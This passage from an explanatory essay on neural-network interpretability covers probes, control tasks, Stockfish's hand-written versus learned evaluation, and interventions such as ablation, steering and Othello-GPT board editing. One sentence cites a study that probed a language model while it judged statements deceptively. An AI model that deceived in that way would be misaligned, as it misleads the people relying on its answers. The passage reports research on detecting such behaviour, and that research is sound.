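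### Confounders

McGrath and colleagues warn of the same problem for the probes, which may detect a confounder, something that usually accompanies the concept, instead of the concept itself. Suppose the number of enemy pieces near the king had a correlation of 0.8 with Stockfish's king-safety score. A probe that used only this number would have an r² of 0.64, and the r² would not show that the probe does not use pawn cover.

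Comparing the probe with the raw input and the untrained network doesn't remove this worry, because counting attackers takes some computation too. An attacker count could therefore become more readable with depth and training, just as king safety would. As with the two invented evaluators, we can distinguish attacker count from king safety only in positions where they diverge. Human games are a poor source of such positions because attackers and weakened pawn cover so often occur together.

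The confounder objection is serious for a broad term like king safety but much weaker for something like a pinned pawn, where few other properties would give nearly the same answers. Either way, checking for confounders requires code that can label many positions. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the study encouraging but raises the concern that the approach would be hard to extend to fuzzier subjects, where nobody can write such code reliably. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) later avoided relying on a fixed list by searching AlphaZero for concepts that people had not yet named.

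### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure how much of a concept a probe learns by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them on new sentences only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

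| Activations and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First layer, probe with a hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Second layer, linear probe | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear probe | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer could memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. It also tended to mislabel "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected "ends like a plural" and "part of a name" separately and combined them itself. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

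Control tasks can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. Probes for parts of speech are slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, and barely more accurate on the second than on an untrained network, but they are more selective on the second layer than on either of the others. This is probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer and the untrained network, and a probe can usually predict a word's part of speech from its identity. A curve of r² against depth in AlphaZero could be misleading in a similar way if an early layer makes a useful confounder especially easy to read.

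*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of these tasks, because random labels produce a task unlike language. The word "love" would have to be always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible probe would only memorise labels. Selectivity is therefore best read as a measure of how little a probe relies on memorised words, and a high value doesn't prove that the network computes the concept.

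### Readable and computed, but not shown to be used

McGrath and colleagues' results support the first of the four claims for many chess concepts, though usually only in part, because most probes were accurate but imperfect. They also support the second claim, because these simple probes did much better on the trained network than on the board or the untrained network. The network itself must therefore have computed something close to the concept, even if it was a confounder.

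As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, probes find only correlations, so they can't establish the third claim, that the network uses the result. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) trained probes on a language model as it judged factual statements truthfully or deceptively, divided the model's activations into features, and changed different groups of them. Many of the features that the probes relied on were mainly signs of the model's behaviour rather than causes of it.

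An average over typical positions is weak evidence for the fourth claim, that the network uses the concept correctly across its range. A probe that was exact on 98% of positions and wrong by two standard deviations on the other 2% would still have an r² of 0.92. If that 2% were endgames in which an exposed king is an asset, the score would hide a clear case of locally triggered competence. Later researchers have applied probes to shuffled starting positions, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), and to Stockfish's network, in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*.

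### Testing use in Hex

Around the same time as the AlphaZero chess study, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect their own two edges of the board. They chose nine concepts that human players learn. One is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other and still connect the pieces.

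They built 2,500 boards for each concept instead of taking them from games. Boards without the concept had the same pieces as boards with it, but the pattern's pieces were scattered at random. This rules out the simplest confounders, such as the number of pieces. As a control, they moved every cell using a fixed random map and ran the network on the scrambled boards. These boards contain the same information as the originals but make no sense as Hex positions, so if a probe does equally well on them, its accuracy doesn't come from what the network has learned about the game.

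Most of the concepts were much easier to detect than in this control. They were easiest to detect in the last layers when completing the pattern would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it would help only later. Two patterns that involve chains along an edge had low selectivity. They were easy to detect even on scrambled boards, perhaps because they can occur in fewer places.

To test the program's play, Lovering and colleagues set up 100 boards per concept on which it would lose unless it used the concept. For example, when the opponent intruded into a bridge, the program had to take the other cell. By the end of training, it could use all seven helpful patterns to win. The other two concepts are cells that a player should leave alone, including dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. The program still played in such cells in 25% of the tests of these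 two concepts.

That failure is hard to interpret, because the program may not have recognised dead cells or may have had no reason to avoid them. Its training rewards winning but not winning quickly, and in a won position nearly every move may lead to a win. In one such endgame, it took longer than necessary to win in 49 of 100 continuations. The dead-cell concept was also less readable than most others, as one would expect if the program gains little from learning a concept that never changes the result. A test of use is most informative when a mistake loses the game, as in the tests of the helpful patterns.

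The program's use of the concepts improved before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that search found the right moves first, and that the network learned the concepts later, as it learned to predict the search's choices. Consistent with this, moves chosen with search began to pass the tests earlier than the moves the network preferred without search. So early in training, the program's good behaviour was not evidence that the network had the concept.

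Even when the program passed a test, it is somewhat unclear which concept it used. It could pass every winning test by blocking a chain that the opponent was about to complete, although pass rates varied between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern mattered too. Lovering and colleagues also didn't check whether the program went wrong on the same boards where a probe misread the pattern. A match would have linked the probe's readings more closely to the program's play, and changing the activations to see whether the move changed would have tested that link directly.

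## Stockfish's hand-written evaluation compared with its neural network

For about three years after August 2020, Stockfish contained both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network, so researchers could compare how the two judged the same positions. Both worked with the same search, and one could be swapped for the other without changing the rest of the program. Probes don't allow this comparison, because they compare a network's activations with labels, not with the judgments of an evaluator built from those labels. Switching to the network brought an immediate gain of about 80 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 61% against the hand-written version.

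In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Aðalsteinn Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson compared Stockfish 14.1's hand-written evaluator with its neural network. Programmers put a king-safety term in the hand-written evaluator, and Pálsson and Björnsson wanted to find out, among other things, whether the network contains anything similar.

### The 13 terms

The hand-written evaluation of version 14.1 adds up 13 terms:

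| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces, valued by type and location |
| Imbalance | Particular combinations of pieces, above all a pair of bishops |
| Winnable | A reduction for endgames that are hard to win, such as queen against rook |
| Pawns | Weaknesses such as isolated or doubled pawns |
| Knights, Bishops | Well-placed pieces, for example on a good central square |
| Rooks, Queens | Pieces on open or half-open files |
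| Passed pawns | The potential to promote a pawn |
| Mobility | The number of safe squares each piece can move to |
| Space | The number of secure squares in the centre |
| Threats | Attacks on the opponent's weak points |
| King safety | Weak squares and pawn shelter around the king, and the enemy pieces that could attack it |

The score is the sum of these terms, all in centipawns, from the point of view of the player to move. Every term has a weight of 1 because the developers had already tuned its scale. Material can run into the thousands, king safety and passed pawns into the hundreds, and the others are usually smaller.

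Stockfish calculates a middlegame value and an endgame value for each term, then blends them into the term's value c, using a share p that depends on how much material is left:

c = p × c(middlegame) + (1 − p) × c(endgame)

Suppose an exposed king lowers the evaluation by 200 centipawns in the middlegame and by 20 in the endgame. Halfway between the two, with p = ½, it lowers the evaluation by 110. The programmers thus wrote into the formula the rule that an exposed king matters less as pieces leave the board, whereas a network would have to learn it.

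The network's designers built some chess knowledge into it too. Its input format records each piece's location together with the king's position. After one shared layer, the program uses the number of pieces on the board to choose which of eight small sub-networks processes the result, so the network can also treat middlegames and endgames differently.

### How well the terms predict the network's scores

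Pálsson and Björnsson drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset that Leela generated. For each position they recorded the 13 terms and the score from each evaluator, without search.

The two evaluators largely agree about material. When the researchers predicted each evaluator's scores from piece counts alone, the resulting piece values were close to the textbook values of three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The network's values were slightly lower and the hand-written evaluation's slightly higher, especially for the queen. Tang and colleagues list similar values that DeepMind derived from AlphaZero: 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

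The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the 13 terms to each evaluator's scores. The fit was almost perfect for the hand-written evaluation (r² = 0.999), as expected, because that evaluation is itself a sum of those terms. The r² for the network was 0.497, so the terms explained just under half of the variation in its scores.

To divide the credit among the terms, they estimated Shapley values, with r² as the quantity to share out. Say that material alone explains 40% of an evaluator's variation, king safety alone explains 10%, and the two together explain 42%. King safety adds 10 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is 6%. Material gets 36%, and the shares add up to 42%. The actual results were as follows:

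| Term | Share for the network | Share for the hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| The other seven terms | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

King safety has the third-largest share in the hand-written evaluation but only the sixth-largest in the network. Its share in the network is less than a quarter as large, the biggest relative drop of any term.

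The network's Shapley shares total 0.749, but they should add up to the r² of the full fit, which is reported as 0.497. The shares in the hand-written column do add up to the r² of their fit, and rounding could account for a gap of only about 0.007. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that reprints the study, gives the same figures and also says that the terms explain approximately 50% of the variation. Neither work explains the discrepancy. The two calculations may have used different fits, since the researchers mention trying two loss functions.

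We therefore don't know whether the terms leave a quarter or a half of the network's variation unexplained. This uncertainty matters less for king safety, which accounts for 2.5% of what the terms explain if the total is 0.749 and 3.8% if it is 0.497, both below the 8.6% for the hand-written evaluation.

A small share means that Stockfish's formula for danger to the king adds little to a linear prediction of the network's score. The network may still account for this danger with a different formula, or by using the same ingredients in a non-linear way. Pálsson points out that this kind of fit also misses anything that affects both players equally. If both kings are badly exposed, the two sides' king-safety scores roughly cancel, as they do when both kings are safe. A strong evaluator could still treat the two positions very differently, for instance by giving more weight to whose turn it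 is when both kings are exposed.

Pálsson and Björnsson also trained linear probes on the network's input and on the activations after its first hidden layer, with similar results. Every term they probed was easier to recover after that layer, though the improvement ranged from hardly any for space to more than fourfold for winnable. Material was the easiest to recover, and king safety and threats were the hardest. Some of the improvement may reflect the input format, because a probe on thousands of mostly empty inputs has many more weights to learn from the same positions. When the researchers divided the positions by number of pieces, the match for king safety was generally poor, though somewhat better early in the game and near the end.

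### Positions where the evaluators disagree

The researchers next looked for positions in which the evaluators favoured opposite sides, and inspected them by hand. They found that the network was generally better at recognising threats that take several moves to carry out, such as forks, attacks leading to checkmate and pawns about to promote. They published four examples.

In one position, Black has two rooks and an extra pawn against White's rook and knight, but White's knight can move to f6, where it attacks the king and a rook at once. The network's score favours White without any search, while the hand-written evaluation does not account for the fork. In another, White has a king and two pawns against Black's king and one pawn, but Black is to move and wins by promoting with check. Only the network's score favours Black.

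McGrath and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's network could anticipate such tactics because it learned to predict moves as well as results. Stockfish's network has only a value output, so learning to predict moves can't be necessary for anticipating them.

The other two examples concern king safety. In both, the attacker can give check immediately with a rook or queen, and the hand-written evaluation favours the attacker mainly because of its king-safety term. The network slightly prefers the defender, which Pálsson and Björnsson consider correct. They found that the hand-written evaluation often overestimates the danger of such checks.

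The defender is also ahead in pawns in both positions, by two in one and three in the other, with the other pieces equal. An evaluator that only counted material would therefore favour the defender too. The examples are good evidence that the hand-written term can raise a false alarm, but they don't show that the network detects that the alarm is false. The network may simply give less weight to attacks.

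### Does the network understand king safety?

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network "clearly understands the idea of king-safety", because otherwise it couldn't evaluate attacking chances correctly. They think it has found a different, more effective way to judge them. They base this conclusion on the quality of the network's evaluations. They had found no feature that matched the king-safety term well, and they did not change any activations to see whether the score changed.

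The inference is stronger than one from ordinary play, because the network produced these scores without search. The poor match with the hand-written term doesn't weaken it, since the scores of a network that evaluated attacks more accurately than the formula would have to differ from the formula's.

But we would also expect a poor match from a network with only a rough grasp of king safety. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need many positions with an exposed king, including some where the attack wins and some where it fails. The two groups would need to be balanced for material and number of attackers. Researchers could use a deep search to determine which attacks work. A network that gave little weight to attacks would do well on positions where the attack fails and badly on those where it wins. The study reports that the network recognised mating attacks better, but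 gives no success rate for either kind of position.

Leela's dataset is also on a list of recommended training data for Stockfish's networks, so the network may have trained on many of the positions in the study, or on very similar ones. Even a high success rate on them would mainly show that the network does well on familiar positions.

The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, in some positions with exposed kings, the network's evaluation is more accurate than the hand-written one without closely following the hand-written formula. It is still unknown whether one part of the network judges king safety or the judgement is spread across many weights.

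Pálsson proposes investigating this by adjusting the ingredients of the king-safety term until it matches the network's activations as closely as possible. The adjusted formula might then show what the network treats as danger. Pálsson warns that the adjustments would have to be limited to ingredients that belong to king safety, or the formula would gradually become an approximation of the whole network. Researchers would still have to decide which ingredients belong. A rook on an open file, for instance, could count as part of an attack or as a well-placed rook.

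### The hand-written term as a control

Researchers have to work out what a neural network feature responds to, how much it contributes and whether changing it changes the output. For the hand-written king-safety term, all of this is known from the code. The code defines what the term measures, the term's contribution to a score is one number in a sum, and setting it to zero changes the score by exactly that amount. This makes the term a useful control. If knowing all this were enough to show that an evaluator uses king safety correctly, the hand-written evaluator would have to use it correctly.

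But the hand-written evaluation overrates immediate attacks by rooks and queens. Suppose that in a position like the published ones, the attacker is 300 centipawns behind in material but gets 400 for king safety, and the other terms are zero, so the evaluation favours the attacker by 100. An attribution would correctly identify king safety as the reason, and removing that term would show that the evaluation depended on it. If the attack doesn't work, both findings are still accurate, but the evaluation they describe is wrong.

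Suppose a researcher found this term as an unlabelled feature inside a network. The positions that activate it most would show kings surrounded by enemy pieces, and "king in danger" would describe them accurately. Raising the feature would worsen the evaluation for the side with the exposed king, as expected from the label. The researcher would have good evidence for the first three claims, that the concept is readable, computed and used. These tests would not reveal the false alarms, because none of them compares the feature with what happens to the king.

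The same applies to features in a language model. A label, an attribution and a successful intervention can together show that a feature carries information about a concept and that the model uses that information. To tell whether the model uses the concept correctly, researchers also need an independent standard of correctness and, as with the two invented evaluators, cases where a cruder substitute for the concept would fail. For king safety, these include positions with many attackers but no real danger, and positions with few attackers but a forced checkmate.

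A defender of features could reply that training can correct a network in ways that tuning can't correct a hand-written formula. Programmers fixed the form of the king-safety term, so tuning could change its numbers but not which factors it included. Training can change everything about a feature, and a feature that often made the network's evaluations worse would raise its loss. A feature's large effect after training on billions of positions is therefore some evidence that the effect is usually helpful. The hand-written term only shows what can go wrong when people choose the formula.

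This is a good reason to expect a trained feature to be more reliable than the hand-written term in positions like those it trained on, but a much weaker reason to expect that elsewhere. Training corrects an error only if the error occurs often enough in the training data to matter, so a feature that fails in rare positions can survive with almost no effect on the average loss. Other parts of the network can also compensate for a misleading feature without correcting it. The network's competence could therefore still be locally triggered, even if it uses the feature correctly in familiar positions.

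Some error in the hand-written term may be tolerable because the term is meant to work with a search, which can follow a rook check for a few moves and show that it gains nothing. A term that gives checks too much weight might even be useful if it directed the search to lines worth examining. Even so, neither the label nor the causal effect measures the term's accuracy.

### Networks trained without a concept

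Researchers can also test whether a concept matters by preventing a network from learning about it. Pálsson and Björnsson did this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), a year after comparing the two evaluators. They trained new networks for Stockfish 15.1, each time leaving out every position that contained one concept. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data, with 3,000 games at each of three search depths. They used the loss in playing strength to measure the concept's importance.

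They chose six concepts. Four of them apply when only one player has a certain kind of piece or pair of pieces:

| Positions left out of training | Score against the full network | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
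| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers invented the last concept as a control. They expected it to be irrelevant, and the result supports this. The rest of the order broadly agrees with chess teaching, which recognises a pair of bishops as an advantage but not a pair of knights.

The missing positions also changed how the networks valued pieces. The network trained without one-sided bishop pairs undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight pairs overvalued the second knight. The network trained without positions in which only one player had a queen undervalued the queen by only about half a pawn. It had therefore learned most of the queen's value from other positions, which could have included some with two queens against one.

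These changes are easier to interpret than the loss of Elo, which depends on how often a concept comes up in games and how much search makes up for a bad evaluation. The method removes training positions rather than a particular feature of the network. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that this may have deprived the networks of other useful knowledge that often accompanies the concept. They limited this risk by choosing concepts that were not too common, so no restricted dataset was more than 14% smaller than the original.

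### Probe accuracy and playing strength

The researchers then asked whether a probe could have predicted which concepts mattered. They trained a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a small neural network to detect each concept from the second layer of Stockfish's network, using a million positions from human games. The probes detected one-sided bishop pairs and one-sided knight pairs with nearly equal accuracy. But leaving out the bishop pairs lowered playing strength by 21.7 Elo, while leaving out the knight pairs lowered it by 10.0, a larger difference than the margins of error can explain.

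This is perhaps unsurprising, because both concepts require only a count of two kinds of piece. If a network keeps track of the pieces, a probe can easily read both concepts, however much they matter to the game. The restricted networks provide further evidence, because probes for the less important concepts did about as well on a network that had never trained on the concept as on one that had. So a probe can read a concept from a network that had no chance to learn what it means for the game.

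Across the six concepts, the correlation between probe results and Elo lost depended on what the researchers compared:

| Probe | Accuracy on the full network | Gain over an untrained network | Gain over the network trained without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Comparing probe accuracy with that on the restricted network improved the correlations, but subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a common precaution in probe studies, did not. If a concept is much harder to read from the activations when it is left out of training, then training on it had shaped those activations, and the concept is more likely to matter for play.

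Pálsson and Björnsson also tested how well a formula based on five of the concepts predicted the Elo loss for the sixth. When the formula used only probe accuracy, its predictions were off by 8.8 to 9.8 points on average, only slightly better than the error of about 10.2 points from guessing the average loss of the other five concepts. When it used the comparison to restricted networks, the best probe's error fell to 3.7 points.

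Six concepts are too few to measure a correlation precisely. A standard approximation converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of concepts. For n = 6 that is 0.58. Converting back, the 95% range around 0.73 runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, and the range around 0.92 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. The data are therefore compatible with probe accuracy being almost useless as a guide to importance, or a very good one. The comparison with restricted networks looks more promising, but 0.92 is the highest of nine correlations and partly depends on the large loss for the queen. The difference between bishop and knight pairs doesn't rely on any of these correlations, and it alone shows that equally readable concepts can differ in importance.

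The better method requires training a new network for each concept. This took about 12 hours on one graphics card for Stockfish's small network, but would be infeasible for a large language model. Once researchers have a restricted chess network, they can also measure the concept's importance directly by having the network play.

The six concepts depend only on which pieces are on the board and the colours of the squares they stand on, so a program can easily find and remove the relevant positions. King safety is not one of the six. It is a matter of degree in nearly every position, and removing all the positions where it mattered would leave a very strange dataset.

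Linear probes can miss information that a network represents. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an autoencoder to compress a chess position from 768 inputs into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. As training continued, a linear probe became less accurate at reading from those 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The rebuilt position still showed this, and a neural-network probe could read it increasingly well, so the information had moved into a form that the linear probe couldn't use. Stockfish's network is also small and compressed, so the low linear-probe scores for king safety may understate how much the network represents. However, the poor match between the king-safety term and the network's final scores doesn't depend on probes.

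### The removal of the hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in July 2023. In a message reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), they called it "probably the best of its class" but said it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and added only about 2 Elo points. By then, the program used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. In version 16.1, the developers replaced it in those positions with a second, smaller network. They removed that network too in version 19, which they say improved play in positions where Stockfish had done badly.

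The decision was based on playing strength, so it doesn't show whether the main network had a better concept of king safety. A gain of 2 Elo shows only that the old code added little in the few positions where Stockfish still used it. Researchers still use terms from the hand-written evaluation as labels, including in attempts to steer Leela.

The developers also said in 2023 that they had hoped to get ideas for new network inputs from the old code, but had not. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) records a November 2025 change that added inputs for threats, a familiar chess idea. Version 19 removed the redundant ones. In the old threats term, programmers decided both what counted as a threat and how many centipawns it was worth. They still specify the threats, but training now determines how the network uses them.

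## What changing a feature shows

Labels, attributions and probes suggest which parts of a network use a concept. Researchers test these suggestions with interventions, in which they change activations while the network processes an input and check whether the output changes as expected. They don't change the weights, unlike in the experiments that retrained Stockfish's network without a concept. Interventions are the main evidence for the third of the four claims, that a network uses a concept it has computed. The strength of that evidence depends on what researchers replace the original activations with and how precisely they predicted the result.

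### Four kinds of intervention

Ablation tests whether an output depends on a component. The researcher runs the network normally, runs it again on the same input with the component set to zero (or to its average over many inputs), and compares the outputs. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with sparse-autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and measured how much each active feature contributed to its preference for "sad" over "happy". The two most important features were one that fires on a wish to be alone and one that fires on sadness. One of the most active features responds to the "be" in phrases like "want to be" and does little to explain the answer. On this prompt and one other, a feature's activation correlated with the effect of removing it at only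 0.12, compared with about 0.81 for its attribution score.

If ablating a component changes nothing, the component may be unimportant, or another may be compensating for its loss. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier work on GPT-2. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, stay largely inactive until researchers ablate the heads that normally supply a name.

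Activation patching tests whether a component carries a particular piece of information. GPT-2 should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find out which components carry the giver's name, a researcher would:

1. run the model on this prompt and on a second one in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John";
2. save one component's activation from the second run;
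3. run the first prompt again with the saved activation in place of the original;
4. measure how far the answer shifts from "Mary" to "John".

The two prompts differ only in who gives the drink, so a large shift means that the component carries information about that.

Steering tests what a feature pushes the output towards. The researcher raises or lowers the feature's activation, often on inputs where it would normally be inactive, and reads what the model produces. Steering needs no second input, but the prediction is usually loose, because researchers only expect the output to change in a way that fits the feature's label, and many different outputs would fit.

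An interchange intervention swaps activations as patching does, but the researcher first writes down an algorithm the network might be using. The algorithm predicts the exact output after each swap, so the experiment can test whether part of the network acts as one of the algorithm's variables.

### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if replacing part of the network's activations always has the same effect on the output as replacing the matching variable in the algorithm. Let b be a base input and s a source input. Suppose a researcher believes that z, a part of network N, corresponds to variable Z in algorithm A. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs (b, s) for which

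N(b) with z set to its value for s = A(b) with Z set to its value for s

Huang and colleagues used a version of this measure when they tested GPT-2 XL's neurons, including in a test where the right answer was the following year.

The invented evaluators from earlier make a small example. The proposed algorithm is

danger = attackers × exposed
score = 2 × danger + m

The base position has 3 attackers, an exposed king and m = 1, so its score is 7. The researcher replaces the value of an internal feature h with its value from a source position. In the first evaluator, h is attackers × exposed. In the second, h is only the number of attackers. The third computes h correctly but calculates its score without using it.

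| Source position | Algorithm's prediction | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Third evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attackers, exposed king | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 attackers, sheltered king | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

The three evaluators' interchange accuracies are 100%, 50% and 0%. The third evaluator scores every position correctly, and a probe could read king danger from h perfectly, but the swaps show that its scores don't depend on h. The second evaluator fails only when the source position has a sheltered king, so its accuracy would also be 100% if every source had an exposed king. Like attribution, an interchange test can fail to show that a network's competence is limited to familiar cases if it tests only those cases.

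### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment used Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layer, and the feature came from the largest, which had about 34 million features.

To steer the model, the researchers fixed the feature at a chosen value c at every token. If the feature's normal activation is f and its direction is d, the layer's activations x become

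x′ = x + (c − f)d

The rest of x stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and the later layers run as usual. The researchers set c to ten times the highest activation they had recorded for the feature. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it had none because it was an AI. With the feature set to this value, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

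Anthropic made the steered model public for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When it wrote a love story, the story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

These results are evidence that the model uses the feature. The researchers chose the label from the inputs that activated the feature, and the label also predicted the effect of activating it on prompts where it would normally be inactive. The output was also coherent, mentioning a toll and fog rather than producing a string of bridge names. Later layers evidently use this direction to produce text about the bridge and related facts the model has learned.

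The experiment doesn't show that the model has mastered the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, since anyone who had would know that a conversation partner isn't the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz find the mistake useful, because many philosophers hold that it must be possible to apply a concept incorrectly. On one such view, training gives the feature the function of representing the bridge, so activating it for anything else is an error. But here the researchers caused the error by activating the feature themselves, so it doesn't show how often the model makes such errors when left alone.

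The feature could also simply make every bridge-related topic more likely. That would produce much of the same behaviour, since the model's knowledge of tolls and fog is presumably stored elsewhere. A stricter test would replace the feature with one representing the Brooklyn Bridge and ask the model which city the bridge is in, what water it crosses and when it opened. If all the answers changed correctly, that would be much better evidence that the feature identifies a particular bridge.

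Templeton and colleagues came closer to such a test with two features for computer code. One is active on functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. When they set this feature to five times its maximum activation while the model processed code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3, with an explanation that the function returned the sum. If the feature only pushed the model towards the topic of addition, the correct sum would be less likely, although this is a single case with very small numbers.

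The other feature fires on coding errors, including division by zero. It responds to a variable misspelled "rihgt" in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising the feature made the model output a false error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the fault. These opposite effects are stronger evidence than the bridge example, where the published results come only from raising the feature.

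*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Anthropic's researchers found that the feature also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, so their findings are compatible with this claim if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. Steering the feature at ten times its maximum activation can't show what these weak activations do.

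Five months later, Anthropic measured the side effects of steering 29 features related to social bias and politics. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same when the steering factor was between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. If both studies used the same scale, the bridge experiment was well outside this range.

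Even within the range, a feature's label did not reliably predict its effects. Increasing a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also raised its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic concludes that the contexts in which a feature fires need not match the behaviour it produces. In a small comparison, prompting had similar side effects, so the problem may not be specific to steering.

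### Othello-GPT's editable board

Researchers could predict the effect of an intervention on Othello-GPT exactly. In Othello, every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the colour of every disc in the relevant lines.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on move lists from 20 million games played with random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games had an error rate of 5.17%.

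Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the model's activations. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong at least 20% of the time, but small neural-network probes got this down to 1.7%. On an untrained model, the neural-network probes were wrong about 25% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done poorly because the model records discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. A black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. Linear probes with these labels were up to 99.6% accurate.

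Both groups edited this internal board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their probe reported a different colour for one square. They had to repeat this in later layers, which would otherwise have drawn on unedited information. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction for the desired state:

x′ = x + αd

where α sets the strength. They tested both methods on 1,000 game positions. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's N highest-rated moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

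| Edit to one square | Errors without intervention | Li and colleagues' method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The model's predictions fit the edited board poorly before the edit (first column) and almost perfectly after it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, so the model can't simply have been reproducing moves from a memorized game. This result is much stronger evidence of use than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, because the rules of Othello determine in advance which moves should appear or disappear.

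Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features. This makes it less likely that the representation of the board is a quirk of one network, although similar features don't show that the networks all use it in the same way.

A transformer processes an input in a fixed number of layers, and this one has eight, too few to work out the board by replaying up to 60 moves one after another. Nanda and colleagues found that the model also records which discs each move flips. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this record affects the model's predictions too.

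*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argued that the model computes the board mainly through many separate rules, each covering a small area. For example, a neuron might respond when someone has just played on A4 and the next two squares in that row are occupied, and then mark those squares as captured. Other neurons would handle other squares and directions. The paper did not rule out that the network also contains a more compact procedure.

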